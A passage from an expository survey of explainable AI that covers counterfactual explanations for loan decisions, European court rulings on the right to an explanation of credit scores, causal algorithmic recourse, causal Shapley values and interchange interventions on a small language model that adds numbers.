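This makes no difference for savings, because savings don't affect income, and a gift of 5,000 would have got her the loan. It does matter for income, because the nearest counterfactual is an income of 100,000, while under the savings equation 85,000 would have been enough. An applicant who believes she needs 100,000 might turn down a job at 90,000 that would have got her the loan.

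The error can also go the other way. If she takes a job that pays 100,000 but spends 3,000 of her savings to move for it, her total is only 210,000 and the bank refuses her again. To predict the result of an action that changes several inputs, the bank would need a model of how those inputs affect one another.

### Whether such statements give causal understanding

Chou, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, deny that current counterfactual methods help people understand causes. They reviewed the algorithms that work on any trained model and judged them by *causability*, the degree to which an explanation gives a human expert a causal understanding in a particular context of use. They found that the algorithms do not rest on a formal theory of causation, and from this they conclude that the resulting explanations report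 spurious correlations and may be mistaken or biased. They add that a counterfactual is better at showing a user what to change than why the present outcome occurred. Baron cites a similar complaint by Verma and colleagues that a counterfactual does not identify the principal reason for a decision.

Baron asks whether a person can gain causal understanding of the model, rather than of the world that the data describe or of the causes she can control. He defines causal understanding of an output as the correct belief that certain inputs caused the model to return that output rather than another. This understanding is partial if the person has identified at least one cause, and full if she has identified all of them and nothing else. Baron then applies Pearl and Woodward's account of causation, in which a cause is something that would change the effect if someone intervened on it. He concludes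 that nearest counterfactuals can give causal understanding of the model but do not reliably give full understanding, and he recommends combining them with Pearl and Woodward's framework.

Chou and colleagues mention models trained on medical X-rays that had learned to respond to a metal token that technicians use when taking the pictures. As in the earlier safety deposit box example, a counterfactual explanation that mentions the token would mislead a doctor who took the token for a symptom, but a developer would correctly learn from it what the model responds to. So Chou and colleagues are right that these methods do not reveal causes in the world, but it does not follow that they reveal no causes.

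Their objection is stronger against explanations found indirectly. Some tools first fit a simple approximation to the system, and a change that reverses the approximation's output may not change the real system's output. Running the altered input through the real system before reporting the change avoids this problem.

Baron says that even a correct counterfactual may give only partial understanding. In the earlier lending examples, when the bank tells the applicant that savings of 30,000 would have been enough, it names one but-for cause of the refusal but leaves out another, her income. Using straight-line distance instead gives a counterfactual that changes both income and savings, which suggests that both had to change, although changing either one would have been enough.

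Counterfactual explanations can also name things that are not causes. If an applicant has enough income and enough savings, the lender whose software checks income first approves her. The smallest change that would have led to a refusal lowers both, so the explanation mentions savings, although the software never looked at them and they were not a cause under Halpern's 2015 definition. A method that only changes inputs and observes outputs cannot detect that savings were not a cause, because it cannot hold an intermediate step fixed, which Halpern's definition relies on.

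Whether partial understanding is enough depends on the purpose. If the applicant wants a loan next year, she may need to know only one change that would be enough for approval, but to contest the refusal she may need to know a cause the bank left out, such as an input it had no right to use. Verma and colleagues' complaint about the principal reason is harder to assess, because calling a reason "principal" requires ranking the causes, and the counterfactual provides only the ranking implied by its distance measure.

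Baron distinguishes real understanding from the feeling of understanding, in response to a possible objection that an explanation succeeds if the user finds it satisfying. People may find an explanation compelling because it is familiar or gives them a clear plan, without learning anything true about what caused the output. Someone who understands has true beliefs about the causes and can draw correct conclusions about similar cases. Baron therefore wants developers to show that their explanations identify real causes before they rely on them, and he thinks regulation may come to require it.

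### Assumptions behind the advice

Many lenders offer counterfactuals as advice, and advice has to fit the life of the person who receives it. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2020) examines counterfactuals alongside principal reasons, the main grounds that US law requires lenders to give when they refuse an applicant. Both pick out a few inputs from many, and the paper finds that they work only under four assumptions that their users seldom state.

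These explanations assume that a change in an input corresponds to a definite action. But an applicant told "Raise your income by 25,000" might work longer hours, change employers or move in with someone whose income counts towards a joint application, and each of these may affect other inputs differently.

Another assumption is that the data alone show how changes in different inputs compare. Dividing by the median absolute deviation treats a change as easy if people commonly differ by that much. But people differ widely in age and place of birth, which nobody can change, and one applicant may need ten years to save what another can save in a month. The spread of savings across the population therefore tells us little about how hard it would be for this applicant to save 5,000.

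The explanation also leaves out how changing the inputs would affect the rest of her life. If she cancelled her health insurance to reach 30,000 in savings, she would get the loan but face a greater risk of ruin. If her income rose, she might lose a benefit that is worth more to her than the loan.

Finally, the advice assumes that the model stays the same, that more of a helpful input never hurts, and that there are only two possible outcomes. A bank that retrains its model every few months may have raised the threshold by the time she has saved the money. In a learned model, savings of 30,000 might lead to an approval and savings of 40,000 to a refusal. Banks also charge different applicants different interest rates, so the smallest change that gets her approved may leave her with the highest rate.

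Barocas and his co-authors see no easy solution. To give advice that suits the applicant, the bank would have to learn a great deal about her circumstances, which intrudes on the privacy and independence that the explanation was meant to protect. Otherwise it has to guess. In either case the bank chooses which of many true statements she hears, and it may choose in its own interest. Some of these problems call for a better distance measure or a causal model, but the bank could deal with the changing threshold just by promising to honour the stated terms for six months.

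### Counterfactuals and weights in European law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. For years it was unclear what companies had to provide. Two courts have now addressed this in cases about credit scores, with somewhat different emphases.

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025, case C-203/22) began when a mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract worth 10 euros a month because an automated assessment had rated her credit as insufficient. Dun & Bradstreet, the credit agency that made the assessment, told her it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting" and claimed the rest was a trade secret. An Austrian court found this explanation inadequate. A second court then had to decide what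 the agency must hand over, and appointed an expert.

The expert asked Dun & Bradstreet to disclose the personal data it had used, the formula, the value it had given the customer on each factor, and the ranges within which different data would have received the same value. The expert also asked for a list of scores calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after the customer's, so that she could check the company's answer. With the formula and the ranges, she could have worked out how any change in her data would have affected her score.

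The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how, according to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). Merely communicating an algorithm is not a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation. The Court said it could be appropriate to tell her how far a variation in her data would have led to a different result. If a company believes the information contains trade secrets, it must give that information to a court or data protection authority, which then weighs the competing interests. National law may not set a general rule that denies access whenever a trade secret is at stake.

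The remark about variation comes close to recommending counterfactual explanations, but it presents them as one suitable means, not a required one. It also does not mention the smallest change, which leaves the choice of distance open. Because it refers to the personal data that the company took into account, it is most naturally read as being about how the software responds to altered inputs. A bank could follow it by telling the loan applicant that an income of 100,000 on the form would have led to an approval, even though she would have been approved if she had actually earned 85,000.

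Germany's Federal Court of Justice applied this ruling on 21 October 2026 in four cases against SCHUFA, a German credit bureau. According to *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score*, a lawyer's summary of the leading case (Pfitzer, 2026), the dispute began with a letter in which SCHUFA sent a man a table of the scores it had passed to businesses over the previous twelve months, with a rating for each type of data. For enquiries from the same bank, the stated probability that he would meet his obligations ranged from 2.13 to 22.43 per cent, and SCHUFA did not explain the difference in the letter.

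The court held that such a letter is not enough where the right to an explanation applies. Pfitzer reports that SCHUFA must explain the criteria by which it rates each type of data and how it weights the types against one another. It does not have to disclose a complex formula or describe every step of the calculation. Pfitzer's summary mentions no duty to say how different data would have changed the score. Rijo (2026), in *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court*, reports the same duty and adds that the court rejected the general claim that such an explanation would reveal a protected algorithm.

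Weights alone would not have told the loan applicant what she wanted to know. From "savings count five times as much as income" she could work out that 5,000 in savings is worth as much as 25,000 in income, but without the threshold of 225,000 she could not tell whether she missed the loan by a little or a lot. SCHUFA's scores are harder still to explain, because the credit bureau calculates the score and the bank decides what to do with it. Someone would need both the bureau's method and the bank's cut-off to say what would have turned a refusal into an approval. Pfitzer notes that the court itself saw that none of the three parties involved has all the information, though the court was discussing proof.

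The judgment does require SCHUFA to provide more than weights in one respect: it must address obvious puzzles in what it sends people, such as widely differing scores. A man who asks why his score was 2.13 per cent in one case and 22.43 per cent in another is asking a contrastive question about two real events. A list of weights would answer it only if SCHUFA also said what differed between the two calculations.

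The right arises only if the score significantly affected the claimant. The Federal Court held that a score does so only if a business relied heavily on it in deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. SCHUFA formally won its appeals because the lower court had not asked whether the scores had this effect, and the cases have gone back to the Higher Regional Court in Dresden. Since a customer can hardly prove how a bank reached its decision, courts are to presume that the score was decisive if SCHUFA passed it on and an unfavourable decision followed soon after, unless SCHUFA can cast doubt on this. The presumption rests on timing, which is weaker evidence than a counterfactual test, because the bank might have refused the same customer for some other reason. It is then up to SCHUFA to raise that possibility.

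In *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* ("Transparency only when it hurts"), the lawyer Hubrig (2026) welcomes the presumption but objects that people now have to suffer a concrete disadvantage before they can find out how the calculation works. Her objection concerns the third purpose Wachter and her co-authors gave for counterfactuals. Someone who plans to apply for a mortgage next year and wants to know what to change has no right to these details until a business has turned them down.

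German law on scoring changed again on 20 November 2026. The new provision creates a further exception to the GDPR's ban on fully automated decisions, according to *Anwendungsbereich des neuen § 37a BDSG bei Scoring-Sachverhalten* (2026), a resolution by the Datenschutzkonferenz, the body of Germany's data protection authorities. The exception concerns when a company may use scores to make such decisions. It does not by itself remove the right to an explanation, because by the Federal Court's reasoning that right does not depend on whether the automated decision was lawful.

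### What experiments on people have found

Courts and researchers both assume that people can use a counterfactual once they have it. Warren, Keane and Byrne tested this in 2022, in *Features of Explainability*, with 127 volunteers and a simple app that judged whether a person was over the legal alcohol limit for driving. Participants saw cases with the app's decisions, then predicted its decisions in new cases. Some had read counterfactual explanations of what would have changed the decision, others had read causal explanations that attributed the decision to a feature of the case, and a control group had read plain descriptions.

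Participants who read counterfactuals predicted the app's decisions more accurately than the control group, but no more accurately than those who read causal explanations. Yet they were more satisfied with their explanations, and trusted them more, than those who read causal ones. This is an example of the gap Baron describes between how helpful an explanation feels and how much it helps.

All the participants found explanations easier to use when they referred to categories, such as whether someone had eaten, than to quantities, such as body weight. Income and savings are both quantities. Methods that search for the nearest change distinguish categories from quantities only when measuring distance, so they may well choose a change that is small by that measure but hard for the reader to learn from.

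Celar and Byrne followed this up in 2023 with four experiments on 731 people. They compared the same two kinds of explanation in a familiar subject, alcohol and driving, and an unfamiliar one, the safety of chemicals. In the first experiment, participants again judged counterfactuals more helpful than causal explanations, but counterfactuals again did not help them predict the system's decisions any better. In the second, participants made the decisions themselves instead of predicting the system's, and counterfactuals improved their accuracy more than causal explanations did. Celar and Byrne suggest that a counterfactual brings two possibilities to mind, what happened and what would have happened otherwise, while a causal explanation mainly brings to mind what happened.

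An auditor who wants to predict what the software will do is like the participants in the first experiment, and gains little from the counterfactual wording. A loan officer who uses the software's explanations to improve her own judgement is closer to those in the second, and may gain something from it.

In the other two experiments the system made mistakes. People had judged more accurately in the familiar subject than in the unfamiliar one when the system's decisions were correct, but they judged less accurately there when its decisions were wrong, whether they were predicting the system's decisions or making their own. They also found the explanations less helpful in the familiar subject. What they already knew about drinking and driving conflicted with what the system did. Even when a nearest counterfactual accurately describes a faulty system, a reader who knows the subject may find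 it harder to learn how the system behaves.

The "causal" explanations in these studies were single sentences of the form "because your intake was high". They did not come from a structural causal model, so the results aren't evidence against using one. The studies compared two ways of wording a fixed explanation. They did not test whether an applicant would do better with the figure of 85,000, which allows for the effect of income on savings, or with 100,000, which ignores it.

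## Recourse and feature attribution when the inputs affect one another

Recourse means the actions a person can take to get a better decision from a system. A nearest counterfactual can misjudge how much the loan applicant must change, because it ignores the effect of her income on her savings. Karimi and colleagues, who devised the loan example, therefore search for actions instead of altered data.

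### From the nearest input to the cheapest action

They treat each action as an intervention in a structural causal model of the applicant's life. Let *x*<sub>*A*</sub> be the data she would have after action *A*, computed with Pearl's three steps, and let *h* be the bank's decision. The search is then:

minimise cost(*A*) over the actions open to her, subject to *h*(*x*<sub>*A*</sub>) = approval

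The cost covers only the inputs she changes herself, and the equations determine how her other inputs change as a result. Each extra dollar of income adds 30 cents to her savings, which the bank multiplies by five, so her total rises by 2.50 dollars, 1 dollar directly and 1.50 through savings. A raise of 10,000 therefore closes her gap of 25,000, bringing her income to 85,000 and her savings to 28,000.

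Karimi and colleagues compare actions on different inputs by dividing each change by the range of that input in a simulated population. By this measure, the raise of 10,000 is about half as large a change as adding 5,000 to her savings, which is the nearest counterfactual. The measure does not count the 3,000 she would save out of the raise, although she would have to go without whatever else it could buy.

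They prove that copying the changes in a nearest counterfactual is guaranteed to work only if the changed inputs affect no other inputs. They also prove that, given the right causal model, the intervention requiring the least effort never takes more effort than an action copied from a nearest counterfactual, because the search includes that action among its candidates.

Karimi and colleagues also tried the method on German credit records. A classifier had rated a 32-year-old man, who wanted to borrow 1,938 over 24 months, as a risky customer. In the nearest counterfactual he was 38, so he would have had to wait six years. The intervention requiring the least effort was to wait one year and borrow 800 less, which by their measure took 42 per cent less effort. The causal model predicted that the repayment period, which he could not choose directly, would then fall to 22 months. Across 50 people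 with unfavourable ratings, advice based on nearest counterfactuals took more effort on average than advice based on interventions, by 39 per cent when the classifier was a logistic regression and 65 per cent when it was a decision tree. But nobody followed the advice. Karimi and colleagues predicted its results with the same causal equations they used to choose the actions, and they had estimated those equations from the same credit records.

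The search also depends on how an action combines with what would have happened anyway. Suppose the applicant gets a raise of 5,000 and a relative gives her 2,500. If the gift comes on top of her usual saving, she has 29,000 in savings and a total of exactly 225,000. If the model instead fixes her savings at 27,500, the savings equation no longer applies and her total is only 217,500. Karimi and colleagues allow both types of intervention, but someone has to decide which one fits before the search begins.

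### What a wrong causal model costs

Suppose the applicant follows the advice and finds a job that pays 85,000, but saves only 10 cents of each extra dollar. Her savings rise to 26,000, her total is 215,000, and the bank refuses her again. She would have needed an income of about 91,700. The mistake was in predicting that her savings would reach 28,000. Testing the software would not have revealed this mistake, because the software does approve an income of 85,000 with savings of 28,000.

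Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2020) prove in *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* that, in general, no amount or type of data would let a bank avoid such mistakes. Their proof uses two causal models that make the same predictions about every population and every experiment but different predictions about an individual.

The loan example can show the same thing. Suppose the factors besides income that affect people's savings are spread symmetrically around zero. In one model, a person who saves 2,500 more than expected at her present income would do so at any income. In the other, the difference changes sign above 80,000, so a person who saves more than expected below that income would save less than expected above it, and vice versa. At each income, both models predict the same spread of savings across the population. They would therefore fit any number of bank records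 equally well, as well as the results of an experiment that assigned incomes at random.

The models make different predictions for the applicant, though. At an income of 85,000, the first predicts savings of 28,000 and an approval. The second predicts savings of 25,500 − 2,500 = 23,000 and a total of 200,000, which is where she started. As with Pearl's patients, nobody can observe both outcomes for the same person. Comparing the applicant before and after a raise comes close, but only if we assume her other factors stay the same. Most people would find the second model far-fetched, but they would be relying on what they know about people, since the data fit both models equally well.

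The proof does not apply to actions on inputs that affect no other inputs. Without knowing anything about how people save, the bank can promise that savings of 30,000 will be enough as long as her income and the approval rule stay the same. The bank may therefore have to choose between advice it can guarantee and advice that is probably much easier to follow.

### Advice that allows for uncertainty

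Karimi and colleagues offer two ways to give advice that will probably work. One predicts what would happen to the individual. Instead of relying on a single savings equation, it averages over many possible equations, giving more weight to those that fit the data better. The result is a probability distribution for what this applicant would save. The method then looks for the cheapest action that satisfies

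E[*h*] ≥ 0.5 + γ × SD[*h*]

Here *h* is the classifier's score between 0 and 1, and the bank approves scores of at least 0.5. The expected score has to exceed that threshold by γ standard deviations, so the advice becomes more demanding as the uncertainty grows. If the bank thought the applicant might save anything from 10 to 30 cents of each extra dollar, it could cover the whole range by recommending an income of about 91,700. The method assumes that outside factors enter each equation as an added term and follow a bell curve.

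The other method drops these assumptions and estimates how an action would turn out on average for a subgroup of similar people. They must match the applicant on everything the action does not affect, such as age and education, but need not match her on savings, which a higher income would change. The method therefore ignores that she saves 2,500 more than expected. In the loan example, people who earn 85,000 save 25,500 on average, for a total of only 212,500. She would hear that she needs at least 90,000, the income at which the average total reaches 225,000.

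Karimi and colleagues tested both methods on a simulated loan system with seven variables. They wrote the system's true equations, so they could check whether the advice worked. When the classifier was a linear logistic regression, advice from a single fitted linear model worked for 19 per cent of people, while the individual method worked for everyone and the subgroup method for about 94 per cent. The average effort required rose from 15.4 on their scale for the single linear model to 18.0 for the individual method and about 22 to 24 for versions of the subgroup method. When the classifier was a random forest, even the single linear model succeeded 94 per cent of the time, so the benefit of these methods depends heavily on the classifier.

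In a smaller simulation, where outside factors were not simply added on, a version of the subgroup method gave advice that always worked, while the individual method's advice worked 95 per cent of the time. The choice of method also depends on what the outside factors represent. The bank should take the applicant's extra 2,500 into account if it reflects a lasting habit, but the subgroup average may be a better guide if it reflects a lucky year. Both methods require someone to know which variables affect which and to rule out hidden common causes.

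### Changing the decision and improving the outcome

A bank refuses people because it predicts that they will not repay. All the advice so far aims to change the bank's decision, whether or not it makes repayment more likely. Suppose a relative gives the applicant 5,000. The gift makes her a safer borrower if savings help people through a bad month. But if savings predict repayment only because careful people tend to have them, the gift gets her the loan without lowering her risk of default.

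*Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2022) distinguishes *acceptance*, a favourable decision, from *improvement*, a favourable change in the outcome being predicted. In its example, a hospital screens visitors for Covid using their symptoms and other data. A visitor who takes cough drops may pass the screening while still infected, whereas vaccination lowers the risk of infection. The method looks for the action that takes the least effort while giving improvement, rather than acceptance, at least a chosen probability. It therefore recommends only actions that change causes of the outcome. To use it, the bank would need a causal model of repayment as well as one of saving.

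Simulations with known equations compared the improvement-focused method with nearest counterfactuals and causal recourse. In one, an employer predicted programmers' skill from their education, experience and activity on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Nearest counterfactuals and causal recourse recommended only changes to the GitHub profile, such as adding contributions. The employer's model then accepted everyone, but almost none of them had become qualified. The improvement-focused method recommended a degree or more experience, and between 93 and 98 per cent of those who followed its advice became qualified, though doing so usually took far more effort.

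In the Covid simulation, at most 1 per cent of people improved under the two older methods, compared with 61 to 95 per cent under the new one. König and colleagues describe the older methods' improvement rates as close to zero wherever people could game the system, but the rates they report for a simpler simulation range from 17 to 25 per cent.

They also argue that advice aimed at acceptance is fragile, because lenders and employers regularly retrain their models. They tested the advice on other models that were trained on the same data and were about equally accurate. In three of the four simulations, these models accepted between 60 and 86 per cent of people who had followed advice from the older methods, and usually more of those who had followed advice from the new one. In the Covid simulation, they accepted at least 91 per cent of people in the first group and between 61 and 95 per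 cent in the second. The paper's statement that other models are "unlikely" to accept people who follow such advice is therefore stronger than its evidence supports.

Recourse advice is more likely to fail if many people follow it. König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025) point out in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* that recourse can change the data used to train the next model. If thousands of applicants use a tool that generates GitHub activity automatically, activity stops indicating skill, and a retrained model will no longer rely on it. Applicants who followed the advice may then be rejected.

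To measure this, König and colleagues retrained models on data in which a third of the records came from people who had followed the advice. In a setting based on real college records, where the model predicted first-year grades, acceptance fell by nearly 80 per cent for nearest counterfactuals and causal recourse. It did not change for the improvement-focused method in this setting or in the five simulated ones. Because the researchers deliberately made effects of the outcome easier to change than its causes, the fall shows how badly such advice can fail but not how often real lenders would give it.

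Even advice to change a cause can stop working when many people follow it. In another example from the paper, 55 per cent of people with a degree are qualified, and the model accepts them all. The people it rejects have no degree and no GitHub activity, and they tend to lack the independence that the job requires. If they all get degrees, only about 18 per cent of them become qualified. Once they make up a fifth of the training data, the retrained model rejects everyone with a degree. König and colleagues show that this cannot happen under certain assumptions about the outside factors, for example if those factors change at random between applications.

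They advise organisations to recommend only actions that improve the outcome. The 2022 paper adds that a bank promising to honour other advice commits itself to decisions it knows to be wrong, while a bank that makes no promise may be wasting the applicant's time. This is a good reason to limit advice but a poor one to withhold information from someone who wants to contest a refusal. *A Causal Perspective on Meaningful and Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2021) gives the example of an insurer whose model rates minivan drivers as safer because cautious people tend to buy minivans. Buying a minivan will not make anybody more cautious, but a driver with a higher premium may well want to challenge the insurer's use of vehicle type. The paper therefore recommends explaining the model in full on request, but guaranteeing only advice that leads to real improvement.

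### When recourse costs one group more than another

A lender can make equally accurate decisions about two groups and still leave the people it refuses in one group with much more to do to qualify. *On the Fairness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (von Kügelgen, Karimi and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which two groups have the same average income, but incomes in one are spread twice as widely. A lender that approves everyone above the average accepts half of each group, but the people it refuses in the more varied group are on average twice as far below the threshold.

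Von Kügelgen and colleagues call recourse fair between groups if the least effort needed to reverse a refusal is, on average, the same for both groups, taking into account how changing one input affects others. Recourse is fair to an individual if she would have needed the same effort had she belonged to the other group. A classifier can make fair predictions without meeting either condition, and equal group averages do not guarantee fairness to individuals. One remedy is to use only inputs that group membership does not affect, but in one of their simulations this lowered accuracy from 86.5 to 65.5 per cent. They suggest that a subsidy or tax break for the disadvantaged group may sometimes be better than changing the classifier.

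### Dividing the shortfall between income and savings

Causal links between inputs also complicate feature attribution, which gives each input a share of the credit or blame for an output. Many attribution tools use Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a cooperative game.

The calculation starts from the average output for a population and ends at the output for one person. It switches the inputs to her values one at a time and records how much the expected output changes at each step. Since the order can make a difference, it averages over all possible orders. For *n* inputs, which together form the set *N*, the share of input *i* is

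φ<sub>*i*</sub> = Σ<sub>*S* ⊆ *N*∖{*i*}</sub> [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

Here *v*(*S*) is the expected output when the inputs in *S* have this person's values. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the inputs in *S* come before *i*. The shares add up to the difference between her output and the average.

Suppose the average applicant earns 95,000 and other factors average zero. Average savings are then 28,500, and the average total is 95,000 + 142,500 = 237,500. The applicant's total of 200,000 is 37,500 lower. Two inputs can be ordered in only two ways, and the result depends on what happens to savings when income drops from 95,000 to her 75,000.

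The simplest method varies the inputs separately. When the first input is switched to her value, savings stay at their average of 28,500, so the expected total falls by 20,000, to 217,500. Switching savings to her 25,000 then lowers the total by another 17,500. Switching the inputs in the opposite order gives the same amounts.

Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, use the causal model to determine what happens to the remaining inputs when some are set. Setting income to 75,000 lowers expected savings to 22,500 and lowers the expected total by 50,000, to 187,500. Setting savings to her actual 25,000 then adds 12,500. If savings are set first, income doesn't change and the expected total falls by 17,500. Setting income then lowers it by another 20,000. Averaging each input's effects over the two orders gives −35,000 for income and −2,500 for savings.

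Frye, Feige and Rowat (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, use only feature orders in which causes come before their effects. Income affects savings, so income goes first and is credited with the whole 50,000.

| Method | Expected total once income is 75,000 | Share of income | Share of savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs varied separately | 217,500 | −20,000 | −17,500 |
| Causal Shapley values | 187,500 | −35,000 | −2,500 |
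| Asymmetric values, income first | 187,500 | −50,000 | +12,500 |

All three pairs add up to −37,500, but the applicant would draw very different conclusions from them. In the last row, her savings count in her favour because she has saved 2,500 more than people with her income usually do, and the bank multiplies that by five. Yet the nearest counterfactual correctly shows that her savings were 5,000 too low for an approval. The asymmetric value compares her with people who earn the same, while the counterfactual compares her with the bank's threshold.

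Heskes and colleagues' method can also split each share into direct and indirect effects. Of the 35,000 that causal Shapley values assign to income, 20,000 is the direct effect of the income figure on the total and 15,000 is an indirect effect through savings. Varying the inputs separately captures only the direct effect.

Heskes and colleagues illustrate the difference with a model that predicts bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C. It predicted about the same number of rentals for two days of about 13 degrees, one in October and one in December. When they varied the inputs separately, the two days got nearly the same explanation, based mostly on temperature, although 13 degrees is cool for October and warm for December. The causal values attributed the predictions to both season and temperature and explained the two days differently, while the asymmetric values put most of the weight on season.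 Heskes and colleagues argue that people explain an event by comparing it with what is normal in the circumstances, which favours the causal versions. They had not tested this on users and call for user studies.

They accept that asymmetric values may suit inputs with a clear order in time, since people often blame the first cause in a chain. But they object that these values can change abruptly when someone adds a causal link of zero strength. Their example is a model that returns 1 when exactly one of two yes-or-no inputs is "yes". When it returns 1, each input gets a share of 1/4. If the modeller declares that the first input precedes the second but has no effect on it, the asymmetric shares jump to 0 for the first and 1/2 for the second, while the causal values stay the same.

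### Which system the shares describe

On the face of it, varying the inputs separately ignores causation. Janzing and colleagues argue the opposite, in a case that Heskes and colleagues set out before rejecting it for their own purposes. Their case rests on the distinction between a person's real features and the inputs to the software. Typing 75,000 into the income field does nothing to the savings field, so the other inputs keep the distribution they had in the population:

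*P*(other inputs | *do*(income = 75,000)) = *P*(other inputs)

Varying the inputs separately is therefore the correct causal calculation for the software. Heskes and colleagues reply that this method gives no credit to causes that act only through other inputs, such as a genetic marker that affects a prediction through a patient's symptoms. They deliberately treat the inputs and the person's real features as the same, so that the causal relations between those features affect the attributions.

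Suppose the bank in the loan example instead ignores income and scores people at five times their savings. The applicant's score is then 125,000, which is 17,500 below average. Varying the inputs separately attributes the whole shortfall to savings, but causal Shapley values attribute 15,000 of it to income, even though the software doesn't use income.

The causal values would badly mislead an auditor checking whether the software uses a forbidden input. But someone asking whether low pay keeps people from getting loans would learn nothing about that from varying the inputs separately, because the software uses only savings. The two methods conflict only if we treat both as explanations of the same causal system. Janzing and colleagues explain the software, while Heskes and colleagues explain how the applicant's circumstances led to her score through the software. If a bank reports one set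 of shares without saying which method it used, the applicant can't tell which of these the shares explain.

Researchers have not settled on one version. The full title of *cc-Shapley* (2026) says that measuring the importance of several features together "needs causal context". For the software alone, that context is simple because each field on the form can change without the others. For the applicant's life, the context has to come from a model like the savings equation, and errors in that model carry over into the shares. Suppose again that people save only 10 cents of each extra dollar, with average income and savings unchanged. The asymmetric values become −30,000 for income and −7,500 for savings, so her savings, which had seemed to help her, now count against her.

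## Causal models of the computation inside a neural network

An engineer can tell the two programs for the bank's rule apart by changing an intermediate quantity. The same kind of test works on a neural network, but a researcher first has to guess the intermediate steps, because developers specify how a model learns but not what it learns (Barez, Wu and colleagues, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of XAI that makes and tests such guesses. A language model can also explain its own answer in words, but this self-explanation is another output that someone has to check.

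The guess is a simple algorithm, written as a structural causal model. The network is a structural causal model too, with a variable for every activation. The algorithm and the network must give the same answers, but this is not enough, because the two lending programs also give the same answers as each other. Changing a step of the algorithm must also have the same effect as changing the corresponding activations in the network.

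### Overwriting activations

The crudest intervention is ablation, which removes a component's contribution by overwriting its activations, for example with zeros or with their average over many inputs. If the network then fails at a task, this is evidence that the component matters for that task. But the component may never produce zeros in normal use, so the network may fail only because its later layers have never received such values.

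Activation patching usually avoids this problem by copying in the activations the component had on a different input. *MIB*, a benchmark paper (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), notes that some researchers also use the term for overwriting activations with zeros or noise. The narrower term, interchange intervention, applies only when the network is processing one input (the base input) and the replacement activations come from another (the donor input).

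An interchange intervention can distinguish the two lending programs. The engineer runs each program on the data of the refused applicant, who has an income of 75,000 and savings of 25,000, but replaces the intermediate quantity with the one the same program computes for a second applicant, who has an income of 90,000 and savings of 30,000. In the program that starts by multiplying savings by five, the new quantity is 150,000. Adding the first applicant's income gives 225,000, and the program approves the loan. In the program that starts by adding income and savings, the new quantity is 120,000. Adding four times the first applicant's savings gives 220,000, and the program refuses the loan.

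### A network that adds three numbers

In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) trained GPT-2 small, an early language model, until it could add any three numbers from 1 to 10 without error. They then tried to find out how it did this.

One hypothesis is that the network first computes *a* + *b* and then adds *c*. To test it, a researcher runs the network on (1, 2, 3) and gets 6. She also runs it on (4, 5, 6), where *a* + *b* is 9, and copies the activations that supposedly hold this sum into the run on (1, 2, 3). If the hypothesis is right, the network should now return 9 + 3 = 12.

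An output of 12 would support the hypothesis, but other hypotheses also predict it:

| What the copied activations hold | Output with donor (4, 5, 6) | Output with donor (4, 6, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| *a* + *b* | 9 + 3 = 12 | 10 + 3 = 13 |
| *b* + *c* | 1 + 11 = 12 | 1 + 15 = 16 |
| *a* + *c* | 10 + 2 = 12 | 13 + 2 = 15 |
| *a* + *b* + *c* | 15 | 19 |
| Nothing that affects the answer | 6 | 6 |

Each number in (4, 5, 6) is three more than its counterpart in (1, 2, 3), so swapping in the sum of any two of them raises the answer by six. The donor (4, 6, 9) separates all five hypotheses. Mueller and colleagues warn that careless sampling of input pairs can leave out the cases that matter.

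Researchers therefore repeat the test on many pairs. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of pairs for which the network's output after the intervention matches the algorithm's prediction. Pîslar and colleagues use it to measure faithfulness, or how well an explanation describes what actually produced the output.

They tested each hypothesis at all 12 layers of the network. Up to layer 4 they could locate *a*, *b* and *c* separately, so the network had not yet added anything. At layer 11 they could locate only the complete sum. Between these layers, the hypothesis *a* + *b* was more accurate than *b* + *c* or *a* + *c*, probably because GPT-2 processes text from left to right and has access to *a* but not *c* when it processes *b*. No hypothesis about a sum of two numbers fitted perfectly.

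The hypothesis that the activations hold the complete sum was 100 per cent accurate at every layer, including those where the network had not started adding. It specifies no intermediate steps and implies only that copying enough of the network's state also copies its answer. Perfect accuracy is therefore evidence of a good explanation only if the algorithm could have failed the test.

### What causal abstraction requires

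The idea behind these tests is causal abstraction, a relation in which a simple causal model predicts the effects of interventions on a more detailed one. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, define it with two translations. One, τ, turns a state of the network *L* into a state of the algorithm *H*. The other, ω, turns an intervention on the network into an intervention on the algorithm. For every intervention *i* that ω covers, the following must hold:

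τ(Run(*L*<sub>*i*</sub>)) = Run(*H*<sub>ω(*i*)</sub>)

Here *L*<sub>*i*</sub> is the network after the intervention, and Run gives the resulting values of all the variables. On the left, the researcher copies the activations, runs the network and translates the result. On the right, she sets *a* + *b* to 9 in the algorithm and calculates the other variables. The two sides must match. Interchange intervention accuracy estimates how often they give the same output.

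In the simplest case, called constructive abstraction, each variable of the algorithm has its own group of neurons, and the groups do not overlap. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a task that psychologists have given to infants and chimpanzees. The task is to decide whether two pairs of objects are alike, meaning that both pairs contain matching objects or neither does. An obvious algorithm checks whether the objects in each pair match and then compares the two results.

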